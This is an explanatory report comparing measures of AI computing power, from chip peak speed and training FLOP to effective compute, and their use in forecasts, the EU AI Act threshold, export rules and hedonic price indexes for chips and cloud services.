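# Which measure of computing power should AI forecasts and legal thresholds use?

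## What the compute measures count and what they are used for

*Compute* is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithmic advances and data among the inputs that drive progress in the most advanced AI. Compute is probably the easiest of these to express as a number, so forecasters use it to project how capable AI systems will become, and lawmakers use it to pick out the models that need closer oversight. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

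"Computing power" can mean the speed of a chip, the speed per dollar, the total speed of all the chips in a country, the number of operations used to train one model, or that number adjusted for improvements in algorithms. These quantities grow at very different rates, so the choice of measure affects the dates in a forecast and which companies a law covers.

### Operations, speed and number formats

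A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or of a cluster, a group of chips that work together. FLOP relate to FLOP/s as kilowatt-hours relate to kilowatts. The A100, a chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at full speed for a week would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). No real training run keeps its chips at full speed all week.

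Installed compute is the combined speed of all the AI chips in a company, a country or the world. It is measured in FLOP/s, though analysts often restate it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Training compute is the total computation used to train one model, measured in FLOP. A data centre that sits idle for a year still counts fully towards installed compute, though it has trained nothing. Rules can apply to either measure. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one reporting threshold for models, in operations, and another for clusters, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster threshold applied to possessing the machines, whatever the owner ran on them.

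A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean less precision and more operations per second. Epoch AI's survey *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the H100's peak at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Total Processing Performance, the measure in US export rules, multiplies speed by bit length, so it gives the H100 the same score in both formats. A plain count of FLOP ignores the format, but Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that a model trained in 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than a 16-bit model with the same FLOP total.

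### Training and inference

Training runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Roughly speaking, a developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

Training compute leaves out whatever happens after release. This omission matters more now that developers can improve answers by using more compute at inference, for instance by having a model generate long chains of reasoning before it replies. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

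Training can also include inference, as when developers run models to generate practice data or have a model play against itself, which further blurs the boundary between the two. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe that stage and because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). A year later, Erben and colleagues cited a share of about 20% for later stages in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They recommend counting every computation that directly updates the released model's parameters and leaving out abandoned experiments. A model's training compute therefore depends somewhat on the definition used, and the gap widens as developers move more work into the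 later stages.

### From dollars to effective compute

A single identity connects the money that somebody spends on hardware with the computation that matters for an AI system's performance:

> effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds × share of peak speed achieved × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying dollars spent on hardware by FLOP/s per dollar gives the hardware's peak speed. Multiplying that speed by the seconds the hardware runs and by the fraction of peak speed it reaches in practice gives the amount of computation in FLOP. For a single model's training run, this amount is the training compute. The last term converts this amount into the FLOP that algorithms from a chosen base year would need to achieve the same performance.

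The *price-performance* of hardware is its FLOP/s per dollar, adjusted for general inflation. Some authors use FLOP per dollar instead, as Epoch AI did in its survey by spreading the price of a chip over two years of use. FLOP per dollar already includes the running time, so multiplying it by seconds counts time twice.

The next two terms, running time and utilisation, cannot grow for long. Leading training runs last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. *Utilisation*, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, is at most 1 by definition and usually lies between 20% and 60% when training language models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, for other chips in the cluster or for an earlier step of the calculation. Because utilisation is measured against the peak on the manufacturer's data sheet, it can fall when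 a new chip has faster arithmetic but no faster memory, even though the cluster finishes the job no later. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) therefore distinguishes utilisation from the computation that a system delivers per unit of time and power. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying only hardware per dollar, investment and algorithmic efficiency, which amounts to holding running time and utilisation constant.

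Algorithmic efficiency has two definitions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines it as performance per FLOP, while Genewein and colleagues define it as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The identity requires the second definition, because performance has no natural unit and twice the FLOP does not give twice the test score. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third within a year. Then 10²⁵ FLOP in the second year are equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, and the last term equals 3.

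The terms also influence one another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its equations, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute developers use for experiments. If spending slows, algorithms also improve more slowly, so a forecaster who lowers only the spending term will overestimate progress. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it would fail if AI systems took over enough of the research to speed up progress without more hardware.

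The common measures take in different parts of the identity:

| Measure | Terms it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | The FLOP/s in "FLOP/s per dollar" | Price, number of chips, running time, utilisation, algorithms |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | Total spending, running time, utilisation, algorithms |
| Installed compute | Dollars × FLOP/s per dollar | Running time, utilisation, the split between training and inference, algorithms |
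| Training compute | The first four terms, for one model | Algorithms, quality of data, compute at inference |
| Effective training compute | All five terms, for one model | Compute at inference; gains that the chosen performance test misses |

Quality-adjusted price indexes for AI output are separate from this chain because they compare what buyers pay for a given quality of output, whatever hardware and algorithms produced it.

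### What 10²⁵ FLOP amounts to

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% of peak it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP every second. At that rate, a training run that uses the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in about 29 days.

In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from specialist AI cloud companies averaged $2.74 per chip-hour on a volume-weighted index, and the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The run would cost about $19 million at the transaction price and $24.5 million at the advertised one. Rental prices also change quickly. The rate on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026).

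Heim and Koessler put the cost of the same 10²⁵ FLOP at $7 million in 2024. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, $7 million buys about 3.9 million chip-hours, and H100s would have to run at about 70% of their 16-bit peak to finish in that time. The price difference explains a factor of about 1.5 in the gap between $7 million and $19 million, and the implied utilisation explains a factor of about 1.8. At $2.74 an hour, the cost ranges from $13 million at 60% utilisation to $38 million at 20%, which are the ends of the usual range. The FLOP total is 10²⁵ in every case. All the dollar figures cover only the final run, not staff or earlier experiments.

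A developer can also calculate the total from the model's design, without knowing anything about the chips. For each token of training data (a word or a fragment of one), training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters that are active for each token. Erben and colleagues applied this rule to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. By this rule, a model of that size passes 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens.

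The rule is less reliable for unusual arithmetic. BitNet, a model design, replaces most multiplications with operations on very short numbers, which use much less energy. Erben and colleagues advise counting the operations that such a model actually performs, but they also suggest that the 6 in the formula might drop to 0.16, a figure they derive from the energy each operation takes rather than from the number of operations. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* warns of this kind of change, in which redefining compute hides an engineering gain.

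### What a forecast needs and what a law needs

A forecaster needs an input that changes steadily enough to project and that predicts capability. These requirements conflict. Genewein and colleagues consider projecting compute easier than predicting capability from it, because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. Price-performance and installed compute are only distantly related to capability. Training compute is more closely related, because a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as training compute rises. But Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts average performance over many tasks only weakly, and performance on an individual task unreliably.

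Effective compute should predict capability best because it accounts for algorithmic efficiency. But it is partly circular as a forecast input, because researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform. A forecaster who uses effective compute to predict performance is therefore already using performance data. This does little harm while algorithms improve at a constant rate, but if the rate changes, the forecaster has no independent measurement that would show the change early.

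A legal threshold needs a quantity that a statute can define, that a developer can know before the duties begin, and that an outsider can check. Heim and Koessler also want it to track risk, to be hard to reduce without making the model weaker, and to rise with cost, so that the burden falls on companies able to bear it. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well. A developer can calculate it from the training plan, and Erben and colleagues judge that companies typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts that a model will cross a threshold. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. The weak point is the link to risk, because compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a compute threshold only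 as a first filter that triggers closer examination.

Heim and Koessler rate effective compute higher than training compute as an indicator of risk, but lower on nearly everything else a law requires. Researchers have not agreed on which performance test to base it on, or on whether to run that test before or after fine-tuning. Nobody can measure effective compute before the model exists, and publishing the figure could reveal a company's algorithmic advances. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators against using it for now, though they think it suits companies' internal safety policies. Peak speed per chip is even more clearly suited to only one job. An export official can read it off a data sheet before a sale, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how many chips anyone will buy.

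Forecasts can also tolerate more measurement error than legal thresholds can. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a forecaster who misjudges it by a factor of two gets the date wrong by roughly half a year. Heim and Koessler argue that, because of this growth, the exact method of measurement is not critical for regulation either. That seems right for the frontier as a whole, but the method matters to a company whose model comes out at 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP under one counting rule and 1.2 × 10²⁵ under another, because the choice of rule determines whether the AI Act presumes that its model poses systemic risk.

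## How official statistics adjust prices for quality

Government statisticians had to decide how to measure computing power long before there were laws about AI. To estimate how much computing equipment a country bought in a year, a statistical office divides the money spent by a price index, which economists call a *deflator* when it is used this way. If spending on chips stays flat while the deflator halves, the office concludes that buyers got twice as much. Any error in the price index therefore causes an error in the estimated quantity.

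Price changes are hard to measure when the product also changes. If a furniture maker switches a table from maple to oak and raises the price, the statistical office can estimate what the oak is worth, subtract that from the increase, and treat the rest as a true price rise. This is harder with chips because a new model usually differs from the old one in speed, number of cores, memory and power use all at once, and nobody sells those differences separately.

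### Unit values, matched models and hedonic regressions

Suppose a company replaces a $100 chip with a $110 chip that is twice as fast. The average price of a chip has risen 10%, but few buyers would say that computing has become more expensive.

A *unit-value index* divides total spending by the total units of performance bought, and compares the result between periods. The old chip cost $100 per unit of speed and the new one costs $55, so the index falls by 45%. The index is easy to calculate because it requires only totals, but it can change when buyers switch products, even if no price changes. If one chip costs $100 and provides one unit of speed, while another costs $300 and provides two, the index falls from $150 per unit to $100 when every buyer switches from the more expensive chip to the cheaper one.

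A *matched-model index* compares only products on sale in both periods. Quality stays constant because the office compares each product with itself. A common version averages the changes in log price:

> ln(P₁/P₀) = Σ sₘ × ln(pₘ₁/pₘ₀)

Here pₘ₀ and pₘ₁ are the prices of model m in the two periods, and sₘ is its share of revenue, averaged over both. In the example, the old chip has no price in the second period and the new chip has none in the first, so both drop out and the index depends only on the other models on the price list. If those prices don't change, the index doesn't either. In effect, the office treats the new chip's extra $10 as the exact value of its extra speed.

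A *hedonic index* uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) traces a plain statement of the idea to the economist Zvi Griliches: relate the prices of different versions of a product to the differences in their characteristics, and the regression will reveal how buyers value them. The time-dummy version pools the prices from two or more periods:

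> ln p = a + Σ bₖ ln zₖ + dₜ + error

In this equation p is the price of a chip, the zₖ are its characteristics, and each bₖ is roughly the percentage by which price rises when a chip has 1% more of that characteristic. The time dummy, dₜ, is the change in log price that all chips in period t share and that their characteristics don't explain. With d set to zero in the first period, the index for period t is e raised to the power dₜ. A dₜ of −0.60 gives an index of 0.55, which means quality-adjusted prices have fallen 45% since the first period.

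The bₖ come mostly from comparing chips on sale at the same time, so two chips are not enough to estimate them. Suppose a long price list shows that price rises in proportion to speed, so b = 1. At the old prices, a chip twice as fast would have cost $200. The new chip costs $110, so dₜ = ln 1.10 − ln 2 = −0.60. If price rises only with the square root of speed (b = 0.5), the expected price is $141 and the quality-adjusted price falls much less.

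| Method | Measured price change |
|---|---|
| Average price per chip | +10% |
| Matched models, other prices unchanged | 0% |
| Unit value per unit of speed | −45% |
| Hedonic, price proportional to speed | −45% |
| Hedonic, price proportional to the square root of speed | −22% |

The two results are identical because dividing price by speed assumes that a chip twice as fast is worth exactly twice as much, whatever buyers pay for speed.

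The choice of method affects published figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began adjusting smartphone prices with a hedonic regression in 2018. Over the next two years, its consumer price index for telephone hardware fell by 24%. Without the adjustment, it would have fallen by 15%.

### The American computer deflator and its critics

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, adopted a hedonic deflator for computers in the mid-1980s, but not all of the early version was hedonic. According to *BEA Deflators for Information & Communications Tech. Goods & Services*, the bureau held the deflator at its 1969 level for all earlier years. The personal computer index it added in 1987 was a matched-model index of IBM machines, which the bureau adjusted by judgement when new models came out.

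One prominent critic, the economist William Nordhaus, rejected hedonic regression because it adjusts linearly for a fixed list of inputs, while the features that determine performance change over time (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*). He measured cost per unit of performance instead. He converted each machine's instructions to a 32-bit standard, counted standardised operations per second, and spread the machine's cost over its use, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. His price series fell far faster than the official one. His method avoids the need to choose a list of characteristics, but it still relies on one, standardised operations per second, and assumes that a computer's value is proportional to it.

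Economists who accept hedonic regression have argued about the time-dummy method. It holds each coefficient bₖ constant over the whole sample, although buyers may value an extra core less once every chip has four. Running a separate regression for each period would remove this restriction, but it needs more products than most price lists contain. The usual compromise is to run the regression on two neighbouring periods at a time and link the results. Gorajek (2021) argues that some influential criticisms of the time-dummy method are flawed, including those in a 2002 US National Research Council report. He also shows that a statistical office can calculate a standard error for any price index, which matters for the microprocessor figures below.

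### When matched models are enough

Others doubted that computers needed hedonic methods. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2000), in *Constructing Price and Quantity Indexes for High Technology Goods*, built matched-model indexes from quarterly prices and sales of individual computers and Intel processors in the 1990s. Their index for Intel's desktop processors fell from 100 to 0.21 between 1993 and 1999, or nearly 60% a year. Their index for desktop personal computers fell about 29% a year, and a hedonic index built from the same data fell at about the same rate.

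A matched-model index can account well for quality improvements if new chips push down the prices of old ones. When a faster chip arrives at a good price, sellers have to cut the prices of older chips to keep selling them, and the index records those cuts. The cuts must come almost at once, and the data must be frequent enough that a new model has only a small share of sales in its first period, when it has no earlier price to compare. In the 1990s data, new Intel desktop processors made up about 6% of revenue in their first quarter, and departing ones about 1% in their last.

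Aizcorbe and colleagues give a formula for the error that remains, under a standard model of demand:

> true change in ln P = matched-model change + (ln φₜ − ln φₜ₋₁) / (σ − 1)

The share φₜ is the fraction of this period's revenue from models also sold last period, and φₜ₋₁ is the fraction of last period's revenue from models still sold this period. The elasticity σ measures how readily buyers switch between models. For Intel's desktop processors, the average shares are 0.94 for φₜ and 0.99 for φₜ₋₁. With these values, the matched-model index misses a price decline of about 1.3% a quarter if σ is 5, and about 5% a quarter if σ is 2. The latter is significant even compared with a decline of 60% a year, so the conclusion that a matched-model index suffices depends on chips being close substitutes.

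The same study found that weights explained much of the disagreement between the methods. The time-dummy regression counts every model equally, regardless of how many units it sold. For desktop processors, the hedonic index and the weighted matched-model index differed noticeably in 15 of 27 quarters, and in 12 of those the gap came from the weights. Aizcorbe and Pho, in *Differences in Hedonic and Matched-Model Price Indexes*, suggest that omitting weights will tend to make hedonic indexes fall faster, apart from any advantage they have in capturing quality.

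### How sticky list prices broke the official index

In the 2000s Intel began marking down fewer of its older chips. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters, but did so for only about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Buyers then got more for their money almost entirely through new models. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of the i5-6400, which Intel launched at $182 in 2015. Its 2017 replacement, the i5-7400, also cost $182 and had the same number of cores and power draw, but was faster. A strict matched-model index records no price change here, however large the improvement.

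The US producer price index for microprocessors was a matched-model index, and its decline slowed to 6% a year in 2009–2013. Byrne and colleagues estimated that prices fell by 42% a year over the same period. They ran a time-dummy regression on each pair of neighbouring years, measuring quality only by the chip's score on benchmark tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). The coefficients on the time dummies for the four pairs of years were −0.44, −1.03, −0.45 and −0.25. Their average is −0.54, and e to that power is 0.58, which means a fall of 42% a year. The estimated yearly falls ranged from 64% between 2010 and 2011 to 22% between 2012 and 2013.

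Byrne and colleagues used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip because they distrusted Intel's later list prices. Intel may have been giving large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list. Or customers may have been paying the list prices, in which case few people would have bought the older chips, and a regression that counts every listing equally would give those chips too much weight. Nobody outside Intel could tell which was true. The economist Kenneth Flamm found no break after 2006 in the relation between list prices and prices at an online retailer, so he doubted that there were hidden discounts. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices can't be used to infer what a large computer maker pays.

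Their results under different choices were as follows:

| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Benchmark score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

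While Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips, every method produced roughly the same estimate. Afterwards, the choice of quality measure mattered even more than the choice between matched models and regression. When quality is measured by technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and cache (fast memory on the chip) instead of the benchmark, the estimated fall in prices in 2009–2013 shrinks to between 12% and 14% a year.

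Byrne and colleagues think quality should be measured by the benchmark, which reflects the performance users get, rather than by technical characteristics, which describe the chip's design. Clock speed tracked performance well until about 2004, when heat stopped it from rising, and Intel then found other ways to make chips faster. Byrne and colleagues argue that the regression on technical characteristics can be right only if chips barely improved after 2004 or buyers placed very little value on the improvement.

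They also point out that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, before any allowance for quality. This figure covers only chips with SPEC scores, about half of the models. Between 2000–2004 and 2010–2013, the average launch price of those chips fell from $511 to $210, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. Some of the 11% may therefore reflect a change in which chips got tested, which weakens the evidence. The authors checked that prices moved similarly in the two groups, but they used a matched-model index, which by their own argument provides little information about the later years.

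### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics found and adopted

The Bureau of Labor Statistics rebuilt the regression from Intel's public price lists and estimated that prices fell 45% a year, close enough to the original result to confirm that its data were comparable. It then changed which characteristics the regression included.

SPEC publishes a "speed" score, for how fast a chip finishes one task, and a "rate" score, for how much work it does when running many tasks at once. The 42% estimate used the speed score. Three Intel chips priced at $117, $339 and $999 had almost the same speed scores (73, 71 and 72), but their rate scores were 132, 183 and 328, mainly because they had two, four and eight cores. A regression on the speed score alone can't explain the more than eightfold difference in their prices. When the Bureau used the rate score instead, its estimate dropped to 30% a year. Byrne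 and colleagues had reported that the two scores gave very similar results, so the disagreement between the two teams is partly factual.

With both scores and seven technical characteristics in the regression, the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices was 9% a year. The Bureau also ran regressions on all 512 possible combinations of these nine variables. The average estimated fall was 14% a year, and the regression on the speed score alone gave the steepest. That regression explained about 65% of the variation in log prices, compared with 96% for the regression with all nine.

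A better fit doesn't settle the question, because Intel charges for cores and cache. These features would predict its price list well even if they missed much of what a new generation does for users. The nine-variable regression also has an odd result: in every pair of years, a higher speed score goes with a lower price once the other variables are included, probably because the variables overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. The speed-only regression, however, has a very high coefficient on speed, about 2.9. A chip 10% faster sold for about 32% more, so each 10% gain in average speed counts as a 32% gain in quality. This is a large part of why the estimate reaches 42% or 45%. The official index was very likely falling too slowly, but a true fall of more than 40% a year looks hard to defend.

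The Bureau built its own index using data from neighbouring quarters and included only chips introduced within the previous 15 months. It kept one performance test, PassMark, in every regression and chose the other characteristics by cross-validation, which estimates each candidate regression on part of the data and checks how well it predicts prices in the rest. The resulting index fell by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. If the Bureau had applied it to desktop chips from January 2009, the producer price index for microprocessors would have fallen by 39% in total by March 2015, instead of 31%. The Bureau concluded that it had understated the decline, but not dramatically. It left laptop and server chips unadjusted in this comparison, so the full gap was probably larger.

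The Bureau of Labor Statistics began using the method in official statistics with the data for January 2018, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). The first regression covered 81 prices, and the procedure selected cores and threads (the number of instruction streams a chip can run at once) alongside PassMark. The estimated price rise was 0.71% in a quarter, but the standard error on the time dummy was about six percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 11% to a rise of 13%.

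Adams and Sawyer later tested the method on real data and on simulated chips whose prices never change during their lives. On the same real data, four hedonic formulas gave price falls between 1.7% and 2.1% for the last quarter of 2017, and they conclude that there is no reason to treat any one formula's result as the true rate. The simple time dummy performed best in small samples because its estimates varied least from sample to sample. A version that treats new and departing chips separately became more accurate than the time dummy only with about 500 observations, several times as many as the market for desktop processors provides.

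Their data also allow a rough check on the competing estimates. Among Intel chips priced between $200 and $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Performance at a roughly constant price therefore grew by 11.5% a year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 10% a year. That rate is close to the Bureau's index, but the calculation covers a longer period than the 42% estimate and assumes that value is proportional to the test score. If value rose with performance as steeply as the SPEC regressions imply, the same figures would give a decline of about 25% a year.

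### Software that absorbs the speed

All these methods assume that faster hardware is more useful to its owner. But if a new computer is twice as fast and its new word processor needs twice as many operations to open a letter, the letter opens no sooner. Critics concluded that hedonic deflators overstate the improvement in computing. Robert Feenstra and Christopher Knittel, for example, examined how changing software and the durability of computers might lead the US adjustment to exaggerate the fall in prices. Durability matters because people who expect to keep a computer for years may pay now for speed that only later software will use.

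A defender of the hedonic index can reply that it measures the price of hardware, and that the owner could still run the old software at twice the speed. If new software wastes operations, the loss belongs in the price index for software. This is sound accounting if somebody actually makes that correction, but it doesn't help a person who must run the new software to open other people's files. It also means that a hardware deflator alone can't measure what users gain from computing. For AI, the deflator would understate the gain rather than overstate it, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

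Statistical offices may also overstate quality growth when they join short comparisons into a long series. A *chained* index multiplies the change from the first quarter to the second by the change from the second to the third, and so on. *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, argues that each link can hold quality constant while the chain as a whole does not. *When Do Chained Deflators for IT Goods Overstate Quality Change?* (Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler, 2026) compared chained indexes with a method that estimates all periods together, and found that the chained index overstated quality growth in 9 of 12 product categories. Official figures can therefore err in either direction, because matched models with sticky prices miss improvements and chaining can add improvements that never happened.

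### Comparing growth between countries

Several European statistical offices adopted hedonic computer indexes later than the United States did, which made growth rates hard to compare. For example, two countries might each raise spending on computers by 5% in a year, but one uses a deflator that falls by 30% and the other a deflator that falls by 10%. The first would report a 50% rise in real purchases and the second a 17% rise, even if both bought the same machines.

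The effect on total output depends on where the computers come from. If each country makes its own and they amount to 1% of the economy, the difference in method adds about a third of a percentage point to the first country's reported growth. If both countries import all their computers, the faster-falling deflator raises real investment and real imports by the same amount, which cancel out in gross domestic product. Byrne and colleagues similarly say that replacing the official index with their own would hardly change measured US growth, because most processors go into other products and net trade in them is small.

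The choice of deflator greatly affects how much the chip industry appears to have grown. If spending on chips had stayed flat from 2009 to 2013, a deflator that falls by 42% a year would imply that the quantity bought grew almost ninefold, while one that falls by 6% a year would imply growth of 28%. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue in *Prices of High-Tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* that errors in deflators change which sectors appear to drive productivity growth, even if they can't explain why the economy as a whole slowed down.

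Studies have found that productivity in information technology grew faster in the United States than in the European Union after 1995. Before attributing such a gap to technology, an analyst should recalculate both sides with the same deflator. Even figures from a single country mix good and bad adjustments. Coyle and Hampton cite David Byrne's estimate that for about 80% of US electronic equipment production, there is little or no research showing that the price indexes used separate quality from inflation.

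### Cloud services

Many firms now rent computing power by the hour instead of buying it, and providers can improve the machines without visibly changing the offer. In November 2017 Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, introduced virtual machines that it described as 14% faster than the previous generation at the same price. If that figure is right, each unit of performance became 12% cheaper. When a service changes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has normally assumed that the price difference between the old version and the new one equals the average price change of similar services. If those prices haven't changed, the improvement doesn't show up in the index, as happened with Intel's chips.

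The Bureau tested time-dummy regressions on the prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from 2017 to 2019. For Amazon it could use the company's own performance rating, and it estimated that prices fell about 3% around the end of 2017 and rose about 7% in late 2018. The estimate was zero in all other quarters because Amazon had changed neither its prices nor its range. When the Bureau replaced the rating with the characteristics of the underlying processors, it estimated a fall of 4% and a rise of 7% to 9%, depending on which measure of clock speed it used. None of these figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Google's prices and products did not change for almost two years.

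The Bureau judged from this that processor characteristics could replace a performance rating, though by early 2023 it had not decided whether to use a model based on them in the official index. A replacement matters because a seller can stop publishing its own quality measure at any time, as Amazon did with its rating in 2021. Microsoft and Google had no equivalent.

### Characteristics and their weights

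Every index in these disputes depends on which characteristics count as quality and how much weight each one gets. In the regression that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in February 2018, the coefficients were 0.16 for the PassMark score, 0.66 for cores and 0.52 for threads. These can be applied to the invented chip that costs $110 and is twice as fast as its $100 predecessor. If the new chip doubles its PassMark score with the same number of cores and threads, the coefficients give a price fall of about 1%. If it doubles the score by having twice as many cores and threads, they give a fall of 57%. The two results differ this much even for a user whose programs run equally fast on both designs.

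Measures of AI computing power also weight a chip's characteristics, usually without a regression to set the weights. Peak FLOP/s is a quality index that counts only arithmetic speed and ignores memory, energy use and the speed of connections between chips. Total Processing Performance also accounts for the bit length of the number format, but leaves out the rest. A chip with the same memory as an H100 but twice its peak speed therefore counts as two H100-equivalents, even if no buyer would pay twice as much for it.

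## Computing power per chip and the export limits based on it

The peak speed on a chip's data sheet is the product of three design figures: the number of arithmetic units, the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, and the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's H100 has 528 tensor cores, which are units built to multiply matrices. Each completes 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle, at about 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives the 990 trillion operations per second that Nvidia advertises. This figure can be calculated without running a program. It is an upper limit, reached only if every unit has numbers to work on in every cycle.

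The same chip reaches only about 67 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers in its ordinary arithmetic units. Nvidia also lists tensor-core rates twice as high as the standard ones, but these apply only to matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Epoch AI's figures and the US export rules both exclude these doubled rates. Comparing one chip's standard rate with another's doubled rate introduces an error of a factor of two.

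### Growth within a number format and between formats

Within a single number format, peak speed has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI found that the 32-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years between 2010 and 2023. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found the same rate for 16-bit speed, or 36% a year.

Switching to a shorter number format adds a separate gain in speed. On average, a chip is about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with 32-bit numbers in its ordinary units. It is about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and about 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Epoch AI rounds the 16-bit gain to tenfold in its summary and calls the estimate very speculative because it had figures for only a few chips. At 2.3 years per doubling, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress.

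Chip designers can't repeat this jump many times, because Nvidia's newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, and the number of bits can be halved only a few more times. A forecaster who extrapolates from the fastest format available each year is projecting a gain that will run out.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) avoids part of this problem by correcting for bit length, but it has also grown much faster than the trend within a number format. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, has roughly 200 times the TPP of the P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI. TPP therefore doubled about every 14 months, whereas doubling every 2.3 years would have produced a 15-fold increase. Much of the difference comes from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. Some also comes from size, because the GB300 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, each close to the largest that manufacturers can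 print. "Per chip" therefore refers to more silicon than it did in 2016.

The matching 2.3-year figures make even the trend within a format look more certain than it is. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter formats adding to that. Rahman also counts those two gains separately, so differing definitions don't obviously explain the gap between 20% and 36% a year. Over five years, growth of 20% a year multiplies performance by 2.5, while 36% multiplies it by 4.7.

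### What peak speed leaves out

A chip has to fetch most of the numbers it works on from memory. Epoch AI found that memory capacity and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the chip, each doubled only about every four years. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about twentyfold in a decade and bandwidth about fivefold, so by the end the chip has to do almost four times as many operations on each byte it fetches to run at full speed. Shorter number formats ease the shortage somewhat, because an 8-bit number takes up half the space of a 16-bit one. Tensor cores make it worse because they speed up only the arithmetic.

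All leading AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory, which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes as stacks of memory chips with very wide data paths. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The silicon that does the arithmetic, whose speed the peak figure describes, took about 13%, so designers spend almost five times as much on memory.

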